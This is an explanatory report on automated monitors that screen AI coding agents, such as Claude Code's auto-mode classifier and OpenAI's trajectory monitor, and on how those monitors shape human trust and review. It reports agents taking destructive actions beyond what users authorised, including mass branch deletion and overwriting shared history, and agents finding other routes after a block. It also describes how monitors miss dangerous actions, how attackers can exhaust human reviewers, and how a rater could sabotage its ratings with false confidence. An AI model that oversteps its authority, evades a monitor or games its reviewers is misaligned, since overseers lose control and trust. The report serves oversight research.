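# Human trust in, and scrutiny of, AI systems watched by automated monitors

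## What automated monitors do and what is left for human reviewers

Companies that run AI systems increasingly use a second automated system to monitor the first. Depending on its design, the monitor blocks harmful actions, raises alarms or passes worrying cases to a person. People usually still have a role, but it differs from the one they had when they checked the AI's work themselves. Someone who knows that software has already screened an AI's output may think better of the AI or check its output less closely, and either can happen without the other. Whether anyone catches what the software misses then depends on how closely that person looks.

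A coding agent is an AI model that works on a software project for a programmer by reading files, editing them and issuing commands to the computer. Suppose the programmer types "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project that developers open to try out changes. The agent lists the branches on the team's shared server, picks out a set by pattern and issues a command to delete them, but the programmer may have meant only the stale copies on one laptop. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, adapts this example from its own incident log.

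The *monitored system* here is the agent. A *monitor* is an automated system that judges the agent's commands. Its verdict is either an *alert*, when it flags or blocks a command, or *silence*, when it lets the command pass without comment. A *reviewer* is a person who judges the agent, the monitor's verdicts, or both.

### A gate before the action

Claude Code originally asked the programmer for approval before running a command or modifying a file. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, handles most of those approvals by allowing or blocking actions.

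The agent first proposes a tool call, a request to use an outside program such as the command line. Fixed rules automatically allow file reads and searches, which carry little risk, and edits inside the project folder, which the programmer can inspect and undo later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model reviews it again, this time writing out its reasoning. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. So if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that job in earlier results or invented it.

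The classifier treats only what the user requested as authorised, not anything the agent chose on its own. A request to "clean up old branches" is too vague to cover a mass deletion on a shared server, so the classifier should block the command. The agent then receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer route, often without involving the programmer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, control returns to the user, or the process ends if no user is present.

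Auto mode spread quickly in 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the first release, a research preview for customers on the Team plan. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a week's notice that new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode. Hall's *PSA* (2026), on the technology site 9to5Mac, reported that the change took effect on 14 August. In October the company announced the same default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, current versions of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan when a person worked in a terminal or the VS Code editor, except for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Users who want manual approval now have to switch to it.

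### A reader of finished records

In March 2026, OpenAI described a different arrangement for the coding agents its staff use. The monitor read the record of what an agent had already done, called a *trajectory*. A trajectory contains everything the agent received, every tool call and the model's written reasoning. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, and it covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. The more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

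Over about five months, this monitor checked tens of millions of trajectories and sent about 1,000 conversations to human reviewers, many of them from deliberate tests. That is at most one in ten thousand. The reviewers therefore see very little of what the agents do, and only what the monitor has selected.

A gate can prevent the deletion of the branches, but it has to judge one command at a time with partial information. A monitor that reads finished records covers the whole session and can connect steps that look harmless individually, but the branches may already be gone. OpenAI later built a design between these two for a model that works unattended for long periods. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the monitor follows the trajectory as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the case and lets the model continue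 if the alarm was false.

### Four jobs for the reviewer

Auto mode mostly removes the job of *approving single actions*, in which the programmer reads a proposed command and says yes or no. Programmers still do this in manual mode and after repeated blocks. They do a coarser version in plan mode, where they approve the agent's proposed course of work before it makes any edits. Many users had already been trying to avoid the job. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

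A reviewer who is *judging alerts* decides whether the monitor was right to flag something. OpenAI's staff do this with the escalated conversations, and so does the user whose session has just paused. How often a person has to do this depends on the system's design. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May included a block by the classifier, but the agent usually found a way around the problem on its own, so a person would have been needed in far fewer sessions.

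*Sampling cleared cases* means checking some of the work the monitor did not flag. It is the only one of the four jobs that regularly finds the monitor's misses, and the easiest to leave unassigned, because no prompt or alert triggers it. Engineers already do part of this job when they review code. At Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, they run agents in auto mode and review the finished code changes. But a command that copied a password along the way may leave no trace in the finished code, so this review could miss it.

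The last job is *judging whether the whole arrangement is safe enough*. OpenAI had to decide this after pausing internal access to its long-running model. Staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new monitor in place. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity and restored limited access. An administrator who turns on auto mode for a whole firm makes the same kind of judgement with less evidence, as does a programmer who keeps the default, on a smaller scale.

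*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight along similar lines, into three roles. Real-time oversight covers single outputs. In systemic oversight, developers look at aggregate behaviour and redesign or retrain the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. One person may hold several of these roles. For example, a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report and also tells the developers about a pattern of errors has two roles.

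The jobs make different demands. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have enough power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive) and fitting intentions. A programmer who approves commands one by one has enough power but runs short of attention. Someone who reads an escalated conversation half an hour later may understand what happened but can no longer prevent it.

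### Measuring what a monitor catches

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring AI as a signal detection task, in which a person or program has to pick out a few bad cases from many harmless ones on imperfect evidence. The *hit rate* is the share of bad cases that the monitor or reviewer catches, and the rest are *misses*. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged. In Anthropic's tests, its classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, a hit rate of 83%. Its false-alarm rate on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees was 0.4%, or about 40 needless blocks.

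Reducing false alarms means missing more dangerous actions. In Anthropic's figures, the quick first pass alone missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions but flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, about twenty times as many false alarms as the full procedure. The second pass removed most of those false alarms but also let more dangerous actions through. That may well be the right tradeoff for a product people use all day, but it means that somebody decided, in effect, how many dangerous commands to leave for the reviewer.

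The 83% comes from only 52 cases, so it is compatible with a miss rate anywhere between roughly 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the count leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. OpenAI's evidence has the same limitation. Its monitor flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, and more, but this is reassuring only about the sort of misbehaviour that employees notice.

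In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of proposed changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The user would have known that the request didn't extend that far. A human reviewer who checks the agent's actions is therefore well placed to catch at least some of what this monitor misses.

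Three further quantities are easy to confuse. The *base rate* is how often bad cases occur before anyone has checked. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, the base rate is 0.1%. It depends on which cases are counted. Claude Code's fixed rules allow the mildest actions without sending them to the classifier, so the base rate at the classifier is presumably higher than it is across everything the agent does. *Propensity* is how often the monitored system itself produces bad cases, regardless of who is watching. *Residual risk* is how often bad cases get through after the monitor, and the reviewer if there is one, have checked. Suppose an agent attempts a reckless deletion once in a thousand tasks. If Anthropic puts a classifier in front of it, the residual risk falls but the propensity stays the same, so the lower residual risk doesn't show that the agent has become more careful.

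### Trust, scrutiny and the ways they go wrong

*Trust* is a person's belief that a system will do what is wanted. Researchers measure this attitude by asking people about it, for instance by having a programmer estimate how often the agent will try something destructive. *Scrutiny* is the effort and attention a reviewer puts into checking a case independently. It shows in behaviour, such as whether the programmer opened the list of branches before approving the deletion.

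A person's stated trust in an AI agent may not match how closely they check its commands. A programmer who thinks the agent is reckless may approve everything because of a deadline, while a colleague who thinks highly of it reads every command because their employer insists. The programmer would appear more sceptical in a questionnaire, but the colleague would appear more sceptical in a log of their behaviour. Adding a monitor can also change trust and scrutiny separately. One person may come to rate the agent as safer but keep reading as before, while another reports no change of opinion but stops reading. An experiment that relies only on a questionnaire would find an effect only in the first person, although only the second will now catch fewer bad commands.

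Behavioural records can mislead too. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, and it takes the contrast as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but careful users would also approve nearly all prompts because most commands are harmless, and a plan offers more to disagree with. To tell careful approval from careless approval, a researcher needs a *planted failure*, a known bad case inserted among the real ones to see whether the reviewer catches it. When Anthropic ran such a test, paid testers caught about one in seven planted commands. The test measured their scrutiny but not what they believed about the agent.

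Reviewers also respond to the monitor. *Compliance* means acting on its alerts, as when a session pauses and the programmer stops the agent. *Reliance* means not checking when it raises no alert, as when the agent runs all night without a block and the programmer accepts the work without looking at the commands. Neither is a mistake in itself. If the monitor removes most of the danger, checking less is a sensible use of time.

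*Automation complacency* is the mistake of checking an automated system less than its actual error rate warrants. A programmer who leaves the agent alone with a folder of scratch files is probably not complacent, but may well be if the agent has access to a live customer database and the classifier is known to miss about one dangerous action in six. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so a drop in checking is not enough to identify complacency without some knowledge of how often the system fails and how much damage a failure would do.

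*Automation bias* means following an automated verdict instead of looking for evidence oneself. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, in which people use the verdict "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It can occur as easily when a monitor raises an alert as when it raises none. A reviewer who confirms an alert about a legitimate deletion without opening the log shows automation bias, even though they appear diligent. Some people make the opposite mistake and override correct outputs because they trust automated systems too little or themselves too much.

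## Three views on what monitoring does to human review

Hardly anyone disputes that companies put monitors over AI agents largely because people cannot read everything the agents do. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this problem oversight saturation. Agents act faster than their reviewers can read, and each additional agent adds more to review. Suppose an agent issues 200 commands a day that need careful review, and each review takes 30 seconds. Reviewing one agent then takes 100 minutes a day, reviewing five takes more than eight hours, and no single person can review ten.

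The reading also gets harder when agents delegate work to one another. The reason for a deletion may be in a message between two agents that the reviewer wasn't following, and ten agents that can all message each other form 45 pairs. Reviewers cope by trusting the output or approving by reflex. Reid and colleagues warn that this can go on unnoticed long before reviewers miss any particular failure.

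People who share this starting point reach three different conclusions about adding a monitor. On the *delegation* view, human approval of routine actions was mostly habit, so an automated check should take it over. On the *erosion* view, the automated check weakens whatever human checking remains, leaving a reviewer who reassures everyone without protecting them. On the *triage* view, the monitor directs reviewers' limited attention to the cases that need it, so less attention to the rest is a gain. Supporters of all three views draw mostly on evidence from control rooms, courts, fact-checking, and coding sessions in which people approved commands without a monitor's help, rather than on direct evidence of how monitors affect reviewers.

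### Delegation: let software decide the routine cases

Anthropic made this case in March 2026, in its engineering post on auto mode. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People who have to approve an agent's commands one after another stop paying close attention. Users accepted 93% of the prompts at the time, and Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue.
2. Tired users look for a way around the prompts. They can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, but somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and it breaks any task that needs the network. Or they can switch off permission checks altogether, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.
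3. A classifier can stop most dangerous commands without interrupting anyone, and a false alarm usually costs the agent one retry and the user no attention.
4. The classifier should therefore decide the routine cases, and people should save their care for work where a mistake would be expensive.

Anthropic says that whether the classifier's 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. The classifier is a large improvement for someone who has switched off all the checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully. A reviewer would need to catch 83% of the dangerous commands to match it. In the test with planted commands, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 89% of them, far more than the paid testers caught, so such careful reviewers may be rare.

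Manual approval also left some commands unreviewed. Many users had written blanket rules for convenience, such as allowing the agent to run any shell command or Python script, so the commands most capable of causing damage ran without a prompt. When a user switches on auto mode, it drops these rules and sends the commands to the classifier. For these users, the classifier checks commands that previously ran unchecked, so there was no human scrutiny for it to reduce.

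Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it asks users to judge which tasks and environments to hand over. Plans also suit human review, since users already reject many of them. But this division of labour assumes that people who no longer see routine commands will still recognise a high-stakes one and read it carefully. The engineering post includes no test of that assumption, which critics of automation have attacked for more than forty years.

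### Erosion: the reviewer who remains gets worse at the job

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they try to replace the operator with automation. They automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, an arbitrary collection that nobody designed as a job. The operator must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

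Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but after a long period of only watching, may overshoot and leave it swinging around the target as an inexperienced operator would. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people most easily recall what they use often. Operators need an up-to-date picture of the plant as well. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time, even though the situation is by definition unusual.

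Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm system therefore has to monitor the display, but Bainbridge did not expect the operator to notice if the alarm system failed after working acceptably for a long time. The classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

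Some decisions are given to a computer because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can. The operator then can't check those decisions in real time, only judge whether they look acceptable. And if the designers chose the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should override the computer's when they disagree. Bainbridge called the operator's job an "impossible task". Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

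The parallel with a monitored AI agent is close but incomplete. A programmer does not need a plant operator's manual skill, and a command is usually held while someone reads it. The half-hour limit comes from watching displays, and reading commands may tire people at a different rate. But her question about the alarm system applies directly to a reviewer who sees only what a classifier has flagged.

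Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, developed the other half of the argument, about false assurance. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen require human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. These policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's errors, but most of the research Green reviews suggests that people do this badly. They follow wrong advice, and they tend to overrule the algorithm in the wrong cases. For example, judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates.

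Green concludes that a nominal reviewer can do harm without making any single decision worse, because the reviewer's presence makes a doubtful algorithm acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a commercial risk score in sentencing, despite its worries about errors and bias in the score. It required a written list of warnings with the score and relied on the judges' discretion for the rest. Green argues that the court should instead have asked whether the score was good enough to show judges at all.

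The reviewer also gets blamed for the system's errors. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man on a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed a sloppy investigation. Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then submit the justification to public review.

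In Green's cases, a person reviews the algorithm with no monitor in between. Adding a monitor could give false assurance to both reviewers and managers. Reviewers may relax because a classifier has screened the commands, and the managers who chose the classifier may be reassured that people still review them.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) applies this line of thought to AI agents, and summarizes its argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more plans, tool calls and reasoning than anyone can follow, so its users take shortcuts. Experienced developers treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. People who investigate less get out of practice, and newcomers who start out with agents may never learn how to investigate.

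Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop that was absent from the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent has done well, and they may train later versions on it. Tired reviewers approve fluent, confident summaries, so this training would favour agents that write them, which makes scrutiny feel even less necessary. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this loop could occur but have not observed it.

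The evidence in this position paper is uneven. Some of it concerns developers who oversee coding agents, but much of the evidence on fading skills comes from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who reviewed an agent's work after a monitor had screened it. It is plausible that relying on a monitor erodes skill as delegating the work itself does, but the paper does not show this.

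None of these critics wants to remove the automation. Bainbridge says that an operator who must notice a rare event quickly needs artificial help, if necessary "alarms on alarms". Green regards the limits of human oversight as an open empirical question and expects better design to improve oversight somewhat, for instance by asking people to commit to a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for properties that can be assessed without judgement, and firm limits on what an agent may do without approval. They also describe expert attention as a scarce resource that designers should use strategically, which is the starting point of the triage view.

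### Triage: spend attention where it does most good

The triage view comes largely from work on *amplified oversight*, also called scalable oversight, which is the use of AI to help people supervise AI. The view assumes that human attention is limited, that people and AI systems make different mistakes, and that something observable (usually the AI's own confidence) indicates which cases the AI is likely to get wrong. If all three assumptions hold, a person should read the doubtful cases and leave the others alone.

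Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two ways to combine human and AI judgement. Raters can see an AI's criticisms before they decide, or people and AI can judge separately and someone combines the results. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, also mostly at Google DeepMind, built a version of the second for *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Their AI fact-checker judged each of 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers 50 times. They took the most common verdict and used the share of samples that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. The AI's verdict stood if its confidence was above 62%, and people judged the other 280 sentences, about one in seven.

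On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Across the whole set, accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3% for the combination. The same raters reached 80.6% when they judged everything themselves, so they were less accurate than the AI overall but still improved the result by reading a small part of the material. When raters on the doubtful sentences could also see the web evidence the AI had gathered, but not its verdict, the combination reached 91.3%.

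By their figures, the AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and about 111 of those were among the 280 that people read. Under this rule, nobody reads the other 125 or so, more than half of the AI's errors, because the AI was confident about them. This is still the right policy for maximising accuracy, because at high confidence the AI was better than the raters, whose verdicts would have added more errors than they removed. But the policy treats all errors alike. A wrong label on a sentence is a small loss, while a single confident mistake by the monitor of an agent with access to a customer database could outweigh everything that triage saves.

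In practice, escalation often follows a different rule. OpenAI's internal monitor sent reviewers the cases that looked bad, while the fact-checking system sent those that looked uncertain. Under either rule, no person reviews a case that the monitor confidently clears unless someone samples it.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explains why escalating more commands to a human reviewer can backfire. Every escalation uses up attention that a later one may need. Turan models a reviewer who is fully reliable for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to 20%. Suppose an attacker hides one malicious command behind 50 harmless ones. If the monitor escalates 88% of the harmless commands, the reviewer has already handled 44 when the malicious one arrives, and approves it about 40% of the time. If the monitor escalates only 26%,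 the reviewer has handled 13 and still catches it. In a related simulation with the same reviewer and 125 commands, escalating everything let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when the monitor escalated 64% of the commands. These results follow from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and Turan acknowledges that the curve was not fitted to real people.

Researchers in this tradition accept much of the erosion view. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a rater given an answer and a persuasive explanation may defer to the AI. Jain and colleagues found this in their own experiment, where raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong. In a later round with more practised raters, the web evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered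 accuracy. Jain and colleagues call the combination of human and AI strengths a "moving target".

Later evidence also challenges the premise about confidence. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which Jain also worked on, used 3,957 items that included unsafe agent actions and deceptive AI behaviour. The majority vote of human raters was right on 62.5% of items and the AI on 65.3%. They erred on different items, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have reached 78%. But across 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and human-AI pairings, even the best routing rule for each combination was on average slightly less accurate than the better of the two sources. The confidence scores did not reliably show which source was right. The study deliberately used tasks on which AI does poorly, so triage may work better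 on easier material. Still, an agent's dangerous actions probably resemble these items more than they resemble sentences from a chatbot.

Jain and colleagues also give reasons to keep people involved even if AI raters become better overall. AI systems may retain odd weaknesses, human values change and people have to be asked about them, and a capable AI rater might sabotage the rating. Sabotage could also undermine triage, because a rater that deliberately gave wrong verdicts could report high confidence in them.

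### How much depends on the reviewer

The three camps overlap in their practical advice. Most of these writers would let software approve harmless, reversible actions and have people review consequential ones. Reid and colleagues recommend much the same but add a cap on each reviewer's load. If the queue exceeded the cap, the organisation would have to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The camps still disagree about how the software affects people's own checking.

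Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous commands and a programmer working alone catches half of them, so 50 get through. A classifier that catches 83% would leave 17 for the programmer. If the programmer still catches half of those, eight or nine get through. If the programmer stops looking, all 17 do, which is still far fewer than 50. Measured by the number of commands that get through, the classifier makes things worse only if the programmer alone would have caught more than 83% and checks much less afterwards.

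Erosion is therefore a weak argument against monitors where people were already checking badly. It is stronger where reviewers were careful, as they may be on high-stakes infrastructure, or where the monitor performs much worse on a new kind of failure than it did in tests. It is strongest where the monitor changes what people are willing to do. If the firm in this example feels reassured, triples the number of agents and stops reviewing them, 51 dangerous commands get through, one more than before it had a monitor. This is the false assurance Green worries about, and measuring a single reviewer's hit rate would not reveal it.

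### Five questions on which the views part

1. Does a monitor change what people believe about the agent? Delegation is safe only if people can tell the residual risk from the agent's propensity well enough to know which tasks are still too dangerous to hand over. If Green is right about false assurance, people will credit the agent with safety that the monitor supplies.

2. Do reviewers check less, and do they check less than the remaining risk warrants? On the triage view a drop in checking is welcome as long as another look would cost more than it is likely to save. Bainbridge and Mitchell and colleagues give reasons to expect the drop to go too far. Anthropic's figures suggest that in routine coding there may have been little checking to lose.

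3. What do reviewers do with alerts and silence, especially after the monitor has made mistakes? Triage requires them to judge each alert on its merits, neither confirming it automatically nor dismissing it after a run of false alarms. Bainbridge expected a long quiet period to lull operators, but she also knew of a plant where they switched to manual control on night shifts unless management was present. Distrust is possible too.

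4. Do people catch what the monitor misses? The case for delegation can survive a mostly negative answer, because it compares the monitor with habitual approval. Triage cannot, at least in the form that Jain and colleagues tested, since it needs people to be better precisely where the AI is weak.

5. Can better procedures keep human checking effective? Green doubts that training and design can fully repair it. Mitchell and colleagues are more hopeful and propose, among other things, enforced breaks, regular work without AI and planted errors. Reid and colleagues also recommend planted errors. Bainbridge had warned against a similar idea, on the ground that operators would stop trusting a system whose failure rate someone had raised artificially.

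## Whether monitoring changes people's estimates of an AI system

A programmer who learns that a classifier now screens a coding agent's commands has three things to estimate: the agent's tendency to issue dangerous commands, the risk with the classifier in place, and the chance that a particular command is dangerous. The classifier lowers the risk but does not change the agent's tendency, and its verdict on a command is new evidence about that command.

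Someone who confuses these estimates and credits the agent with the classifier's work may later run the agent where the classifier doesn't operate, or give it a kind of task the classifier performs badly on.

### What a careful reviewer should conclude

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far a verdict should change a reviewer's mind about one command. Write b for the base rate, h for the monitor's hit rate and f for its false-alarm rate. The chance that a command is dangerous is then

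- after an alert: bh / [bh + (1 − b)f]
- after silence: b(1 − h) / [b(1 − h) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

For example, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% might check a million commands, 1,000 of which are dangerous.

| | Hit rate 90% | Hit rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands flagged | 900 | 500 |
| Dangerous commands passed in silence | 100 | 500 |
| Harmless commands flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
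| Harmless commands passed in silence | 989,010 | 989,010 |
| Chance that a flagged command is dangerous | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Chance that a silently passed command is dangerous | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 2,000 |

With the better monitor, silence lowers the chance that a command is dangerous from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900. An alert raises it to about 8%, so about eleven in twelve alerts are false. This happens because harmless commands outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so even a 1% false-alarm rate produces about ten times as many false alarms as there are dangerous commands.

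If a monitor has a hit rate of 50%, a command that passes without an alert is five times as likely to be dangerous as one that passes the better monitor. When dangerous commands are rare, the absence of an alert multiplies the risk by roughly the monitor's miss rate, which is 10% for the better monitor and 50% for the other. The value of an alert depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the better monitor's false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, almost half of its alerts would be for dangerous commands.

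The one-in-1,000 figure is also an average, and a reviewer often knows something more specific about the command. Suppose one in 20 mass deletions on a shared server is a mistake. If the better monitor performs as well on these as on other commands, a mass deletion that it does not flag still has about a 1 in 190 chance of being dangerous, which is about five times the risk of an ordinary command that nobody has checked.

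The residual risk follows from the same table. If the monitor blocks everything it flags, 100 dangerous commands in a million get through with the better monitor and 500 with the worse one. The agent's propensity for dangerous commands is one in 1,000 in both columns, and the reviewer can't infer it from the existence of a monitor. A company may install a monitor because it is careful, in which case it probably trained its agent carefully too. It may also install one because the agent has misbehaved, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. Without knowing the reason, a reviewer has no grounds for thinking better or worse of the agent.

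A monitor's track record is more informative than its presence, provided its hit rate (the share of dangerous commands it flags) is known. Suppose reviewers confirm 900 real alerts in a million commands. That record implies that the agent attempted about 1,000 dangerous commands if the hit rate is 90%, but about 1,800 if it is 50%.

A clean record has the same weakness. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if something has not happened in n independent trials, its rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in n. If an agent has issued 3,000 commands without a confirmed alert, dangerous commands that the monitor would catch could still occur at a rate as high as one in 1,000. The agent may then attempt as many as one dangerous command in 900 if the monitor catches 90% of them, or one in 100 if it catches 10%. A catch rate measured on known failures also may not hold for new ones.

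### No direct test of an algorithmic supervisor

A researcher could test whether people reason this way by telling some participants that an algorithm supervises an AI, others that a person does, and a third group that nobody does. Each participant would then estimate how many of the AI's next 1,000 commands will be dangerous, and how many of those will get through. A limited search found no such experiment with an algorithm as the supervisor.

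Most related research asks people whether they trust "the AI tool" or something similar. That wording does not distinguish the agent's propensity to misbehave from the residual risk once it is monitored. Someone who thinks the agent is reckless and the classifier is excellent could reasonably answer yes or no, depending on whether they take "the tool" to include the classifier.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, varied automated supervision of a human advisor rather than an AI system. Their 157 online participants played students planning a semester's courses with the advisor. In one version the advisor worked alone. In another the advisor could ask an AI to check the schedule, and in a third the AI monitored the conversation automatically and flagged invalid courses. In half of the versions the advisor at first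 overlooked an invalid course, but the advisor or the AI always corrected the mistake before the schedule was final.

Participants who saw the slip trusted the advisor less and were less willing to use it again. Whether an AI was checking made no significant difference to their trust in the advisor, and they did not place significantly more trust in an AI that caught the slip. Kim and colleagues had expected supervision to reduce the error's effect. The averages were in that direction, with the smallest drop under automatic monitoring, but the study was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect reliably and may have missed a smaller one.

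These participants seem to have judged the advisor's tendency to make errors separately from the risk that remained after correction. Every schedule ended up valid, but they still lost trust in an advisor who had needed correcting, as a careful reviewer would think right. It is doubtful that the result carries over to coding agents. People may hold a professional responsible for an error in a way they would not hold a program. Participants also saw the error happen, whereas a programmer may never notice that a classifier blocked a command and the agent found another route.

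### When one AI vouches for another

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence about an AI with an automated checker, and it suggests the opposite. They asked 162 people to judge 15 answers, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers had prompted the model to write some plausible false answers, so on average 30% were wrong.

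Each participant received one of three aids: the full article, the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer, or a language model's explanation. The instructions introduced the explanation with the words "A different AI will check the answer". Participants later rated their trust in the AI that had produced the answers. Trust averaged 5.4 out of 7 among participants given the explanation, 4.1 among those given the full article, and 4.3 among those given the paragraphs. All three groups had evaluated answers of the same quality.

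The group with the AI check also accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only about 70% were right. The other two groups accepted 71.5% and 64.7%. Combined with each group's overall accuracy, these figures imply that people with the AI check caught roughly 40% of the wrong answers, compared with about three-quarters for people with the full article.

The extra trust was in the AI that wrote the answers. Participants trusted the explanations about as much as others trusted the article or the paragraphs, with averages between 5.5 and 5.7. People who trusted the answering AI more also accepted more of its answers (a correlation of 0.57), while trust in the explanations, article or paragraphs had almost no relation to acceptance (0.06).

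The checker was not a real monitor, so it is hard to judge how much of this would happen with one. The researchers had prompted it to justify each answer, so its role was closer to defending answers than inspecting them, though it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. No group heard only that a second AI had checked the answers, so the effect of that announcement can't be separated from the effect of reading a persuasive argument. Irons and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have first led participants to accept more answers, and that participants then trusted the answering AI more because they concluded from this that it was accurate.

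Still, the participants' reasoning was reasonable, because an AI probably is accurate if a competent, independent checker approves nearly all of its answers. They misjudged the checker's hit rate, for which they had only the researchers' description. A programmer who sees a classifier approve command after command is in much the same position unless the company has published the classifier's miss rate and the programmer has read it.

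Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, studied how people respond when a second opinion often disagrees with an AI. In their first two experiments, with 428 and 516 online workers, people decided whether a film review was positive or negative after seeing an AI's recommendation. Some of them also saw a second opinion on every review. The second opinion made people less likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether those were wrong or right, and both effects were clearest when it disagreed with the AI often. Overall accuracy did not change significantly in the first experiment, probably because many of the disagreements were about reviews the AI had judged correctly.

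The second experiment also varied whether participants believed the second opinions came from other people or from another AI. The results were similar in both cases. Lu and colleagues conclude that the content of a second opinion matters, mostly regardless of its stated source.

In a third experiment, 336 participants could ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Those who asked accepted fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. People who choose when to ask may have some sense of which recommendations are doubtful.

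The two studies' results are compatible if people respond mainly to whether the second source supports the first. Acceptance rose in the study by Irons and colleagues, where the checker usually argued for the answer, and fell in the film-review experiments, where the second opinions contradicted the AI often enough to matter. A classifier with as few false alarms as Claude Code's will seldom contradict the agent, so its users are probably more like the participants in the Irons study. But a second opinion gives an explicit verdict on every case, while a monitor shows the user nothing when it allows a command. Another limitation is that Lu and colleagues measured people's decisions, which can change even if their beliefs about the AI's error rate do not.

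### Judging an AI by what the filter lets through

A monitor can raise people's estimates of an AI system even if they don't know the monitor exists. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a paper on features that help chatbot users judge factual accuracy, cites earlier research in which removing incorrect statements from a chatbot's answers raised users' trust. Users judge a chatbot by the answers they see, and removing errors improves those answers.

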